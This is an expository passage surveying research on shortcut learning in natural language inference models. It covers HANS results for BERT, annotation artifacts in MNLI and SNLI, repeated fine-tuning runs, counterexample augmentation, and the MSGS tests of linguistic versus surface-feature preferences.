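Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. For each, HANS has five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. With 1,000 pairs from every template, the dataset has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into one label, "non-entailment", because the line between them was often unclear.

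BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the heuristic happened to be right.

| Heuristic | Example where it fails | BERT when the heuristic is right | BERT when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
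| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

A model that always answered "entailment" would score 50% on HANS, so a model can score a little above 50% overall while getting nearly all the non-entailments wrong.

BERT recognized about half the time that a clause after "if" or "unless" need not be true, but it scored 0% on both passives and swaps. Three older models without BERT's pre-training mostly did worse. One of them, SPINN, took a parse tree as part of its input but got no more than 11% of the non-entailments right for any heuristic, so supplying the grammar didn't ensure that the model used it either.

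McCoy and colleagues thought BERT probably had the necessary grammar. An earlier study had found that the same pre-trained model handled subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling a verb's subject from other nouns. They doubted that fine-tuning on the much smaller MNLI dataset had removed this ability, and concluded that MNLI gave too little indication of how subjects and objects matter for inference. This is the missed connection that Min and colleagues later described, although success at agreement is only indirect evidence for it.

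### How the shortcuts got into the data

MNLI contains few examples that penalize a model for relying on word overlap. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these pairs by learning a second shortcut about negation, which leaves 128 pairs, out of nearly 393,000, as evidence against the heuristic.

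Other shortcuts need only the hypothesis. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced them to the habits of crowdworkers who had to write many sentences quickly. They studied MNLI and its predecessor SNLI, whose premises are image captions. SNLI's instructions gave workers the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a neutral hypothesis. Workers seem to have copied this pattern, so "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment and purpose clauses became signs of a neutral pair. For contradictions, workers often added a word such as "nobody" or "never".

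Annotators seem to have written some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, and MNLI shows a similar trend. Researchers call such traces of the writing process annotation artifacts.

To measure the artifacts, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Because the correct label depends on the premise, this classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which scores about 34% on SNLI and 35% on MNLI. It scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) got 69% and 55% with a recurrent network.

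Poliak and colleagues tested a model that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. One of the six was built from annotations of semantic roles, with hypotheses such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing". The model reached 86.6% accuracy on that dataset, above the best published result of 80.6%. A high score there was therefore no evidence that a system had related the participants to the event in the premise.

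Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into an easy set, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard set, which it had not. The best of three full inference models scored 87.6% on MNLI's easy pairs and 64.1% on its hard ones. The gap is only a rough measure of reliance on artifacts, because some hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons. Developers can't solve the problem by simply deleting the easy pairs, because removing every contradiction containing "no", for example, would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

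A model may not use every cue in its data. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premise only at test time. The accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa fell to about 35%, the same as always choosing the most common label, while an older recurrent model still reached 45%. This suggests that the pre-trained models relied less on the hypothesis alone, although a missing premise is such unusual input that they may have defaulted to one label.

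Benchmarks with these cues still inflate current systems' scores. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested fine-tuned encoders (models like BERT) and large language models on text pairs without nouns, which can convey little about who did what to whom. Every system that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI. These systems kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool existing models.

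### Are the test sentences fair?

Some HANS sentences, such as "The lawyer by the actor ran", are grammatical but odd, and their oddness might cause a model to fail. McCoy and colleagues tested human readers to check this. Crowdworkers scored 76% on HANS, compared with the 92% that other researchers had found on MNLI, so the sentences are harder for people too. Three linguists scored 97%.

Crowdworkers were right on 75% of entailments and 77% of non-entailments, so their mistakes did not lean towards either label. BERT labelled nearly everything as entailment, so almost all its mistakes were on non-entailments. Odd sentences can explain a lower score but not this bias, and "The doctor visited the lawyer" is not an odd sentence.

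Another objection is that the models lacked necessary knowledge. To see that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", a reader must know that a whole clause can follow "believed". McCoy and colleagues therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction they needed. BERT also did almost perfectly once similar pairs were added to its training data. This shows that BERT could learn the distinctions, but it doesn't show that pre-training had supplied them.

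The objection is stronger for some other challenge sets. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) tests whether models detect what an unusual phrasing suggests. A speaker who says "Larry caused the car to stop" instead of the simpler "Larry stopped the car" suggests that he did it in some unusual way. Three encoders trained for inference scored between 0% and 2.7% on 188 pairs. They almost always answered "neutral", which is never counted as correct in this test. Word overlap can't explain that, because it would have led them to answer "entailment". The models may have failed to detect this suggestion, but "neutral" is also a defensible answer for a model trained to judge what must be true.

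### One hundred runs of the same training

The HANS results for BERT came from a single fine-tuned model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run used the same pre-trained weights and training pairs, and only the order of the pairs and the starting weights of the small output layer varied.

The runs all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and two runs gave the same label to 93% of the sentence pairs on average. They differed far more on HANS, especially on examples where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer.

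| Non-entailment in HANS | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" / "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| "The actors saw the author who the judge advised" / "The author saw the judge" | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge" / "The athlete saw the judge" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
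| "The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

BERT's 0% on swaps in the original HANS study was at the bottom of the range. But even one of the best runs, which got two-thirds of the swaps right, failed on almost every passive, so it had not learned a general rule about who did what to whom.

This variation is direct evidence against the strong reading of the assumption. All 100 runs started with the same linguistic features and could learn from the same examples that those features matter. If pre-training instilled a firm preference for grammar over word overlap, the runs should have converged on grammar. Instead, the outcome depended on chance details of training, and a developer could not have told a good run from a bad one from MNLI scores alone.

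McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can settle on many different sets of weights that fit MNLI about equally well, and that nothing in BERT favours the ones that respect syntax. A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports the idea of distinct solutions. It reports that the runs that did relatively well on lexical overlap and the runs that failed ended in separate regions of low error, with higher error between them.

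### Larger encoders and longer training

The worst HANS results come from the smaller BERT model after brief fine-tuning. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, 2020) and Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (*Generalization in NLI*, 2021) tested larger models. The table gives overall accuracy on HANS, where always answering "entailment" scores 50%. Bhargava and colleagues trained each model with a widely used program and again with their own.

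| Model (millions of weights) | Tu and colleagues | Bhargava and colleagues, standard program | Bhargava and colleagues, own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-medium (42) | – | 51% | 52% |
| BERT-base (110) | 63% | 54% | 69% |
| BERT-large (340) | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| RoBERTa-base (125) | 74% | 73% | 78% |
| RoBERTa-large (355) | 77% | 80% | 82% |

Larger models do better on HANS, but RoBERTa-base, which was pre-trained on about ten times as much text as BERT, matches BERT-large with about a third of the weights. Switching programs alone changed BERT-base's score by 15 points, so small differences between published HANS scores mean little.

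Longer fine-tuning helps too. Tu and colleagues found that BERT stopped improving on MNLI after about three passes through the training data but kept improving on HANS until about the tenth. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) likewise reports much better HANS results beyond ten passes. Developers normally stop training when the MNLI score levels off, which may be before the model has learned from the rare pairs that contradict the shortcut.

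Tu and colleagues tested whether those rare pairs were responsible. They counted 727 non-entailments in MNLI in which every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise, while McCoy and colleagues counted 261. They then removed non-entailments from the training data, starting with those with the most word overlap. HANS scores fell sharply, and most pre-trained models were close to chance after 6.4% of the data had been removed. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop.

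Pre-training helped, since a BERT network with random starting weights scored 50% on HANS even when trained with all the counterexamples. It let the models learn from a handful of counterexamples, but they did not reject the shortcut without them. This supports the weak reading of the assumption, at least for the grammar in HANS.

The same benefit did not appear on PAWS-QQP. The ordinary question pairs used for training include 247 counterexamples, yet the pre-trained models scored between 36% and 43% on the challenge set, while BERT with random starting weights scored 41%. Sentences in PAWS-QQP are longer than those in HANS (21 words on average versus nine) and have more complex structures. Tu and colleagues conclude that some distinctions need many more examples than others.

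Bhargava and colleagues reasoned that ordinary fine-tuning might corrupt the linguistic knowledge a model gains in pre-training, so they also tried freezing the pre-trained weights and training only small added layers, called adapters. This did not lead the models to use more of the grammar. RoBERTa-large scored 76% on HANS, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning, and BERT-base stayed at chance.

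A better HANS score also doesn't mean that the shortcut has gone. Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI pairs on which the models' predictions were uncertain and misspelled some of the words at random. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base became 12 to 36 points more accurate on entailments and 8 to 29 points less accurate on contradictions, even though misspellings reduce overlap and so might be expected to make "entailment" predictions less frequent. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the models relied on whatever overlap remained once they could no longer detect subtler patterns.

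In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-base reproduced the original failure, scoring 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on HANS's lexical overlap non-entailments. A much larger model can show the same imbalance. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) lists Llama 3.1 8B, in a configuration labelled "Prompt", at 91.7% on MNLI and 98.9% on HANS entailments but 42.3% on non-entailments. Researchers also use HANS pairs to test prompted models, as in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), though these models may not have learned from MNLI's labels.

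### When the shortcut appears

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, investigated when BERT acquires the shortcut. If BERT already had it before fine-tuning, MNLI would not be the cause. They fine-tuned BERT-large on increasing numbers of MNLI pairs, leaving out neutral ones, and trained a linear probe to predict the correct inference label from the vectors in layer 23 of 24. They took a lower probe score on HANS than on MNLI as a sign of the shortcut.

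| Training pairs | Probe on MNLI | Probe on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% |
| 100 | 58% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 73% | 58% |
| 16,000 | 86% | 72% |
| 8,000 from MNLI and 8,000 from HANS | 83% | 83% |

They conclude that the heuristics are absent after pre-training and grow with the amount of MNLI data. The table is consistent with the first claim, but scores near 60% are weak evidence for or against any rule. The evidence from DeBERTa, a later encoder, is somewhat firmer, with 68% on MNLI and 70% on HANS before fine-tuning. The claim of steady growth has less support, because the gap is no wider at 16,000 pairs than at 8,000. They also could not fully explain the sudden drop on HANS at 8,000, which was milder in the final layer.

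After fine-tuning on 16,000 MNLI pairs, the model's answers on HANS were at chance, but the probe could recover the right label from the model's vectors 72% of the time. Fine-tuning had evidently left some relevant information in the vectors that the answers did not reflect.

However, the probe may have learned part of the task from the labels it was trained on. A second method uses no labels. It presents each pair once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", then looks for a pattern in the vectors that gives the two versions opposite truth values. This method barely beat chance on HANS, so the information may be present but hard to extract without labels.

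More MNLI data seems to strengthen the shortcut in this study, while Tu and colleagues found that more passes through the data weakened it. These findings are compatible because Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux made only five passes and their data would have contained few counterexamples. Even by Tu and colleagues' higher count, 16,000 random MNLI pairs would include only about 30 with complete overlap.

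### Using a shortcut less without doing better

In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) tested whether question-answering models do better on new data when they are trained not to rely on a shortcut. Their models learned from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a stretch of a given passage. They examined seven possible shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each one, they split the test questions into two groups by a property that the shortcut exploits, such as the distance between the answer and those words, and measured reliance as the difference in accuracy between the groups.

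They then applied three methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts to BERT-base and tested the results on three other question-answering datasets. The method that reduced reliance most on average also lowered scores on the other datasets by 5.3 points. Another method, which makes a model less confident on examples that a shortcut solves, raised those scores by 2.3 points. When they used this method against the nearby-words shortcut, scores on the other datasets rose by 2.8 points, but reliance on that shortcut increased.

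Datasets share shortcuts, so success on a second dataset doesn't show that a model has begun to use the intended features. Every shortcut that models learned from SQuAD could also be learned from at least one of the other datasets, and training on TriviaQA increased their reliance on all seven. Only training on AdversarialQA, whose writers tried to fool a model trained on SQuAD, reduced reliance on every shortcut that affected the models more than it affected people.

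## Training experiments in which linguistic features compete with shortcuts

A low score on HANS can't show whether a model lacks the grammar it needs or just doesn't use it. To find out, researchers can control how often a shortcut fails in the training data and measure how many failures, if any, it takes before a model uses the linguistic feature instead.

### Adding swapped sentences to MNLI

Min and colleagues used this approach to compare their two hypotheses. If BERT fails because it doesn't use linguistic features it already represents, a few examples of one construction should also improve its answers on others. If its representations are inadequate, it should need many examples of each construction.

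They built the extra examples from MNLI's own sentences. They used the parse trees that come with the corpus to find sentences whose subject and object are both full noun phrases, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", and swapped the two to get "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The original sentence was the premise and the swapped one was the hypothesis, and the pair was labelled neutral. They made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 pairs, the largest of which increases the size of MNLI by only about 0.3%. They added each set to MNLI's training data and fine-tuned BERT 15 times on each mixture.

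Some of the pairs were odd. For example, the swap turned "The carriage made a lot of noise" into "A lot of noise made the carriage". Others were wrongly labelled, because if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer too. Accuracy on MNLI still stayed at about 84%.

Adding 101 pairs to BERT's training data raised its average accuracy on the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer from 28% to 46%. Accuracy reached 71% with 405 added pairs and 73% with 1,215. On HANS's own subject-object swaps, accuracy rose from 19% to 100% with 405 added pairs, even though the HANS sentences use different words from the added ones.

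Accuracy depended heavily on how Min and colleagues built the pairs. When they kept MNLI's original premise and made the swap only in the hypothesis, accuracy reached just 44%. In the example above, the original premise is "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection", which lacks the word "contain", so the new pair is not a clean counterexample to word overlap. Passive sentences also helped less than swaps, reaching 54% at best.

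The control examples were sentence pairs with the words of both sentences shuffled and a random label. These should have helped if BERT only needed to learn that nothing follows once word order is lost. They did not reliably improve its scores, which ranged from 19% to 35%, so BERT needed examples in which a change in grammar changed the label.

### Gains and losses on other constructions

The swaps also changed BERT's answers on constructions they did not directly illustrate. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning on the 1,215 extra pairs. It includes the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the right answer, because a model can do better on non-entailments just by answering "entailment" less often.

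| Construction in the premise | Overlap wrong: before | Overlap wrong: after | Overlap right: before | Overlap right: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 41% | 89% | 100% | 86% |
| Relative clause ("The actors called the banker who the tourists saw") | 33% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Conjunction ("The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists") | 45% | 81% | 83% | 66% |
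| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 1% | 13% | 100% | 67% |

The results on prepositional phrases and relative clauses are the best support for a missed connection. Averaged over both kinds of pair, accuracy rose by 17 points on prepositional phrases and 20 on relative clauses. A thousand swapped sentences seem unlikely to have taught BERT these constructions from scratch.

Training on 1,215 extra passive pairs did not help with the HANS passives either, leaving accuracy at 1%. Min and colleagues take the results on passives as support for representational inadequacy, suggesting that BERT's pre-training may not give it a strong representation of the passive and that fine-tuning would need many more examples to create one. But Tenney and colleagues' probe identified core semantic roles very well from the larger BERT model's vectors, and assigning those roles requires handling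 passives. The information is therefore unlikely to be missing altogether, though it may be hard to extract.

The swaps helped little on the examples that test HANS's other two heuristics. Accuracy rose from 5% to 23% where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of the premise's words, and from 13% to 18% where it is a complete unit of the premise, such as a clause. Across all of HANS, including the entailments, accuracy rose only from 57% to 62%.

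Some of the gains also have a simpler explanation. All the added swaps fit the rule "if the hypothesis reorders the premise's words, it doesn't follow", which a program could apply without any grammar. The rule gives the right answer on the non-entailments with prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions, because all of them rearrange the premise. It fails on passives. "The senators helped the managers" keeps the order of "The senators were helped by the managers" but doesn't follow from it, while "The managers helped the senators" reverses the order and does follow. The extra training also made BERT worse on passives overall, with average accuracy falling from about 50% to 40%.

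This rule can't be the whole explanation, because BERT still accepted two-thirds of the entailments with passives, and it improved from 2% to 50% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where the order stays the same. But the shuffling control doesn't exclude the rule, because BERT could not have learned it from pairs with random labels. The experiment shows that a few hundred examples can change how BERT handles several constructions at once, but it is less clear that BERT now works out who did what to whom.

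### Ease of extraction against counterexamples

MNLI already had some counterexamples to word overlap before anyone added more, but they weren't enough to stop models from relying on it. In the Gothenburg seminar, Pavlick explained this by saying that a feature has to be accessible as well as present. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, by Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), tests a precise version of this explanation, which predicts that the easier the target feature is to extract compared with the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples a model will need before it uses the target feature.

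Each task in the study asks for a yes or a no. An example can have both the target feature and the shortcut, neither of them, or only one. If a training set contains only the examples with both and those with neither, the two features are equally good guides to the answer. Examples with only the shortcut break the tie, and their share is the counterexample rate:

counterexample rate = training examples with the shortcut but not the target feature ÷ all training examples.

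With 20 such examples in a training set of 2,000, the rate is 1%. Lovering and colleagues measure how much a trained model uses the shortcut by its errors on new examples of the same kind. They compare how easy the two features are to extract using the ratio of their description lengths, MDL(shortcut) ÷ MDL(target). A harder feature takes more bits, so a ratio above 1 means the target feature is easier to extract.

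The first experiments trained a small recurrent network on artificial data, in which the features could be separated completely. The training set had 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. The counterexample rate ranged from 0% to 50%.

| Target feature | Bits needed for the target feature | MDL(shortcut) ÷ MDL(target) |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 290 | 1.259 |
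| The first two numbers are the same | 175,740 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 242,200 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 397,640 | 0.001 |

When the target feature was the presence of a 1, which is as easy to detect as the shortcut, the presence of a 2, the network made no errors even when only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the target feature was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the training data contradicted it.

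The largest bit counts, such as 397,640, are worse than no compression, because 200,000 yes-or-no labels can be sent in 200,000 bits without a probe. Lovering and colleagues explain that their probes overfitted the small early blocks and then made confident mistakes on later ones. The figures rank the features by difficulty, but the sizes of the gaps mean little.

### Twenty pairs of features in English

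In their main experiment, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained models to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. The target feature was whether a sentence obeyed one of three rules of grammar. They paired these rules with shortcuts such as sentence length, tense or the presence of certain words to make 20 training sets.

| Rule | Shortcut | Grammatical, with the shortcut | Counterexample |
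|---|---|---|---|
| The verb agrees with its subject | The noun just before the verb is singular | "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" | "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" |
| A word like "ever" falls within the reach of a negation | The sentence contains a negative word | "No student who was wrong ever resigned" | "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" |
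| A question word fills a gap later in the sentence | The main verb is in the past tense | "I knew what he recognized yesterday" | "I knew what he recognized someone yesterday" |

For each pair of features, they began with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. They then introduced counterexamples at rates from 0% to 50% and recorded the lowest rate at which a fine-tuned model's F1 score exceeded 99.

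The results supported the prediction. The rank correlation between the ratio of description lengths and the rate of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 (a Google model that turns one text into another) and −0.50 for GPT-2. A value of −1 would mean that the pairs with the easiest target features always needed the fewest counterexamples, and 0 would mean no relation. In most cases the ratio predicted a model's behaviour better than the description length of either feature alone.

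For some pairs of features, the models needed no counterexamples. When the target feature was clearly easier to extract than the shortcut, they used the target feature even though both fitted the training data perfectly. The strong reading of the assumption is therefore true of some features, and the ratio roughly indicates which ones.

BERT and T5 learned each of the 20 target features to over 99% accuracy when there was no competing shortcut, but in the other pairs they could fail to use the target feature when an easier one was available. An older network built on fixed word vectors learned only 11 of the 20 target features without a competing shortcut, so some of its failures occurred because it could not extract the target feature.

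Lovering and colleagues therefore propose that a representation encodes a feature well enough only when the feature is as available as the surface features of the text. In practice, developers usually ask whether a probe can recover a feature better than some baseline. By the proposed standard, a probe score of 95% for semantic roles is little reassurance if the same model can detect word overlap after seeing a handful of examples.

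This evidence is limited in two ways. First, the probes described earlier keep the pre-trained model's weights fixed, but Lovering and colleagues let all the weights change while they measured description length. Their measure therefore reflects how quickly the whole network can learn a feature, and includes anything the network learns along the way. Second, they measured the target feature by training the network to tell counterexamples from sentences with both features, which is the same distinction a fine-tuned model must make to pass the final test. The two measurements being correlated are therefore more alike than the words "probe" and "behaviour" suggest. The measure may still be the right one for a developer, because end-to-end training also changes all the weights.

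The result is also only a correlation. The 20 pairs come from three rules of grammar, so they are not independent, and the features differ in ways other than ease of extraction. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link. To test for one, they suggest training a model on an intermediate task such as parsing, to make a grammatical feature easier to extract, and then checking whether the model needs fewer counterexamples. With the area under the learning curve in place of description length, the correlation still ranged from −0.56 to −0.81 for the four pre-trained models, but it disappeared for the older network.

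### Features learned early and preferred late

If pre-training makes linguistic features easier to extract, a model with more pre-training should need fewer counterexamples. Warstadt and colleagues tested this with the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), which pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features.

| Type | Feature | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Contains an irregular past verb | "The cats slept" | "The cats meow" |
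| Linguistic | Contains an adjective | "Lincoln was tall" | "Lincoln was president" |
| Linguistic | Uses the control construction | "Sue is eager to sleep" | "Sue is likely to sleep" |
| Linguistic | Main verb ends in "ing" | "Cats who eat mice are purring" | "Cats who are eating mice purr" |
| Surface | Begins with "the" | "The cat chased a mouse" | "A cat chased a mouse" |
| Surface | Is longer than a set number of words | "The cat chased a mouse" | "The cat meowed" |
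| Surface | Contains "the" | "That cat chased the mouse" | "That cat chased a mouse" |
| Surface | Has "the" before "a" | "The cat chased a mouse" | "A cat chased the mouse" |
| Surface | Has capitals like a title | "The Cat Chased a Mouse" | "The cat chased a mouse" |

The control construction is the subtlest of these. In "Sue is eager to sleep", "eager" describes Sue, who is also the one who would sleep. In "Sue is likely to sleep", "likely" describes the whole event rather than Sue.

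Suppose a model is trained on sentences like "The tall lawyer slept", labelled yes, and "A lawyer slept", labelled no. The label could depend on the adjective or on "the", and both rules fit the training data. The test sentences contain only one of the two, as in "A tall lawyer slept". The model will answer yes if it has learned to use the adjective and no if it has learned to use "the". The sentences in the actual experiments are longer, and the test sentences come from different templates than the training sentences, so a model can't succeed by memorising a sentence pattern.

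The linguistic bias score sums up the answers. It is a standard measure of agreement, the Matthews correlation, between the model's answers and the linguistic feature on these test sentences:

score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and TN are the numbers of yes and no answers that are correct under the linguistic rule, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong yes and no answers. A model scores 1 if it always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature. If a model makes the same number of mistakes on each label, its score is twice its accuracy minus 1, so 90% accuracy gives 0.8.

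Warstadt and colleagues pre-trained 12 versions of RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They added the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimated was pre-trained on about 30 billion words. They carried out 3,471 fine-tuning runs in all.

The models were first given control tasks with only one feature to learn. Most did almost perfectly, including on sentences from new templates, but models pre-trained on less than 100 million words had difficulty with adjectives and the control construction. The researchers excluded from the comparison any model that had failed the relevant control tasks, since a preference between two features means little if the model can detect only one.

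When the linguistic feature and the surface feature both fitted every training label, only RoBERTa-base consistently preferred the linguistic feature, and even it often relied on the surface feature. All the models with less pre-training clearly preferred surface features. A model pre-trained on 100 million words could thus recognise all four linguistic features and still not use them when a simpler feature fitted the labels.

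The researchers then replaced a small part of the 10,000 training sentences with ones in which only the linguistic feature matched the label, a method they call inoculation.

| Words of pre-training | Share of such sentences at which the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The change was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
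| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already under way at 0% |

For the models with 1 billion words of pre-training, 30 sentences out of 10,000 were enough. This result is good evidence for the weak reading of the assumption. It also shows that pre-training gives models a preference for linguistic features as well as the features, and that the preference takes far more text to learn than the features do. Warstadt and colleagues point out that ELMo and BERT, the first pre-trained models with major successes on language-understanding tasks, were pre-trained on amounts of text in the range where the preference begins to appear.

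The averages combine very different results for different features, so it would be misleading to say that RoBERTa generally relies on grammar or on shortcuts. The models rarely used sentence length, even without counterexamples, but they relied much more on capital letters than on any linguistic feature. RoBERTa-base usually relied on a linguistic feature rather than the presence of "the", even when "the" matched the labels perfectly.

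Warstadt and colleagues also tried a feature closer to meaning, whether a sentence contains a pair of opposites such as "little" and "big". Even without a competing feature, only RoBERTa-base could learn it, so they dropped it. MSGS therefore contains only features of form, and none of its tasks requires a model to work out who did what to whom.

### MSGS in the BabyLM challenge

With no counterexamples, RoBERTa-base had only partly shifted towards linguistic features, which suggested that still more text might make the preference firmer. Some later evidence came from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on no more text than a child might hear, up to 10 million or 100 million words depending on the category. In 2023, the organisers announced MSGS as a hidden test two weeks before the results were due, so that teams could not tune their models to it (Warstadt, Mueller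 and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*).

They used six of the 20 combinations. The table gives the linguistic bias scores for two of the best entries and for two models the organisers included for comparison, both trained on much more text.

| Linguistic feature against surface feature | RoBERTa-base (about 30 billion words) | Llama 2 (2 trillion tokens) | ELC-BERT (100 million words) | Contextualizer (100 million words) |
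|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control construction against "the" | 0.46 | 0.93 | −0.51 | 0.88 |
| Control construction against word order | −0.58 | 0.23 | −0.46 | 0.71 |
| Main verb against "the" | −0.95 | −0.77 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| Main verb against word order | −0.94 | −0.96 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Adjective against "the" | 0.36 | −0.19 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Adjective against word order | −0.57 | −0.74 | −0.53 | −0.35 |
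| **Average** | **−0.37** | **−0.24** | **0.10** | **0.24** |

Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, was trained on vastly more text than RoBERTa-base but still preferred the surface features on average. More text alone therefore does not guarantee the preference that the strong reading needs. Two models trained on only 100 million words slightly preferred the linguistic features. ELC-BERT lets each layer draw on the output of all earlier layers, and was trained for over 450 passes through the text. Contextualizer was trained on the same passages many times in different contexts. The organisers conclude that changes to a model's design, and to the order and form of its training text, can strengthen the linguistic preference.

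RoBERTa-base does worse here than the 2020 results would suggest, particularly when main verbs compete with "the". This is partly because the six combinations leave out sentence length, which models seldom use as a shortcut, and keep "the" and word order, which they often use. The organisers also filtered out sentences with rare words and used different fine-tuning settings. Given the results of McCoy, Min and Linzen's hundred runs, these settings could plausibly change which feature the model relies on.

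MSGS scores in the competition's main ranking are higher, such as 0.24 for RoBERTa-base and 0.47 for ELC-BERT, but those averages include five control tasks with no competing feature, on which most models score close to 1. A model can therefore have a positive average even if it usually picks the surface feature. Samuel's *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) plots the control tasks separately for this reason. Boot-BERT, the strong entry described in that paper, scored 0.96 on main verbs against word order and −0.99 on main verbs against "the".

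*More Room for Language* (2024) used MSGS to study how looking up text during pre-training affects a language model, and fine-tuned each model 20 times on every combination. Length was generally the hardest surface feature for the models to detect, and irregular verbs were the easiest linguistic feature. This fits Lovering and colleagues' account that models seldom use length as a shortcut because they can't easily extract it.

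The BabyLM challenge no longer includes MSGS. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) lists seven fine-tuning datasets in the 2025 evaluation, and *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists seven in the 2026 one. Both lists include MNLI but not MSGS. The competition therefore still rewards high scores on data that contain the overlap shortcut, but it doesn't test whether models rely on that shortcut.

### New shortcuts from added examples

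Developers who find a shortcut in their data can add counterexamples, as Min and colleagues did, but the new examples may contain a shortcut of their own. Lovering and colleagues mention this concern and credit it to earlier work, including *When does data augmentation help generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020), which used artificial sequences of numbers. According to Warstadt and colleagues, that paper found that counterexamples easily moved models away from a shallow rule but less easily towards a deep one.

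In an example with real words from MSGS, irregular verbs competed with capital letters. As the number of counterexamples grew, the models pre-trained on 1 million words eventually stopped relying on the capitals, but they never began to rely on the verbs. A developer who checked only for reliance on capitals would have counted this as a success.

McCoy and colleagues had met a similar problem when they added HANS examples to BERT's training data. Min and colleagues report that this also improved BERT's performance on another challenge set about word overlap, but only for sentences about as long as those in HANS. BERT had evidently learned something about short, templated sentences as well as grammar. Min and colleagues used varied sentences from MNLI to avoid this, but their swaps may still have trained BERT to predict non-entailment whenever the word order changes.

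Some evidence suggests that a more balanced set of examples reduces the problem. Min and colleagues mixed swaps with passives, so some of the added pairs were entailments in which the nouns changed places. With 405 mixed pairs, BERT got 64% of the overlap non-entailments and 92% of the entailments right. With 405 swaps alone, it got 71% and 77% right. The mixture improved accuracy on the non-entailments slightly less than swaps alone did, but it avoided most of the drop in accuracy on the entailments.

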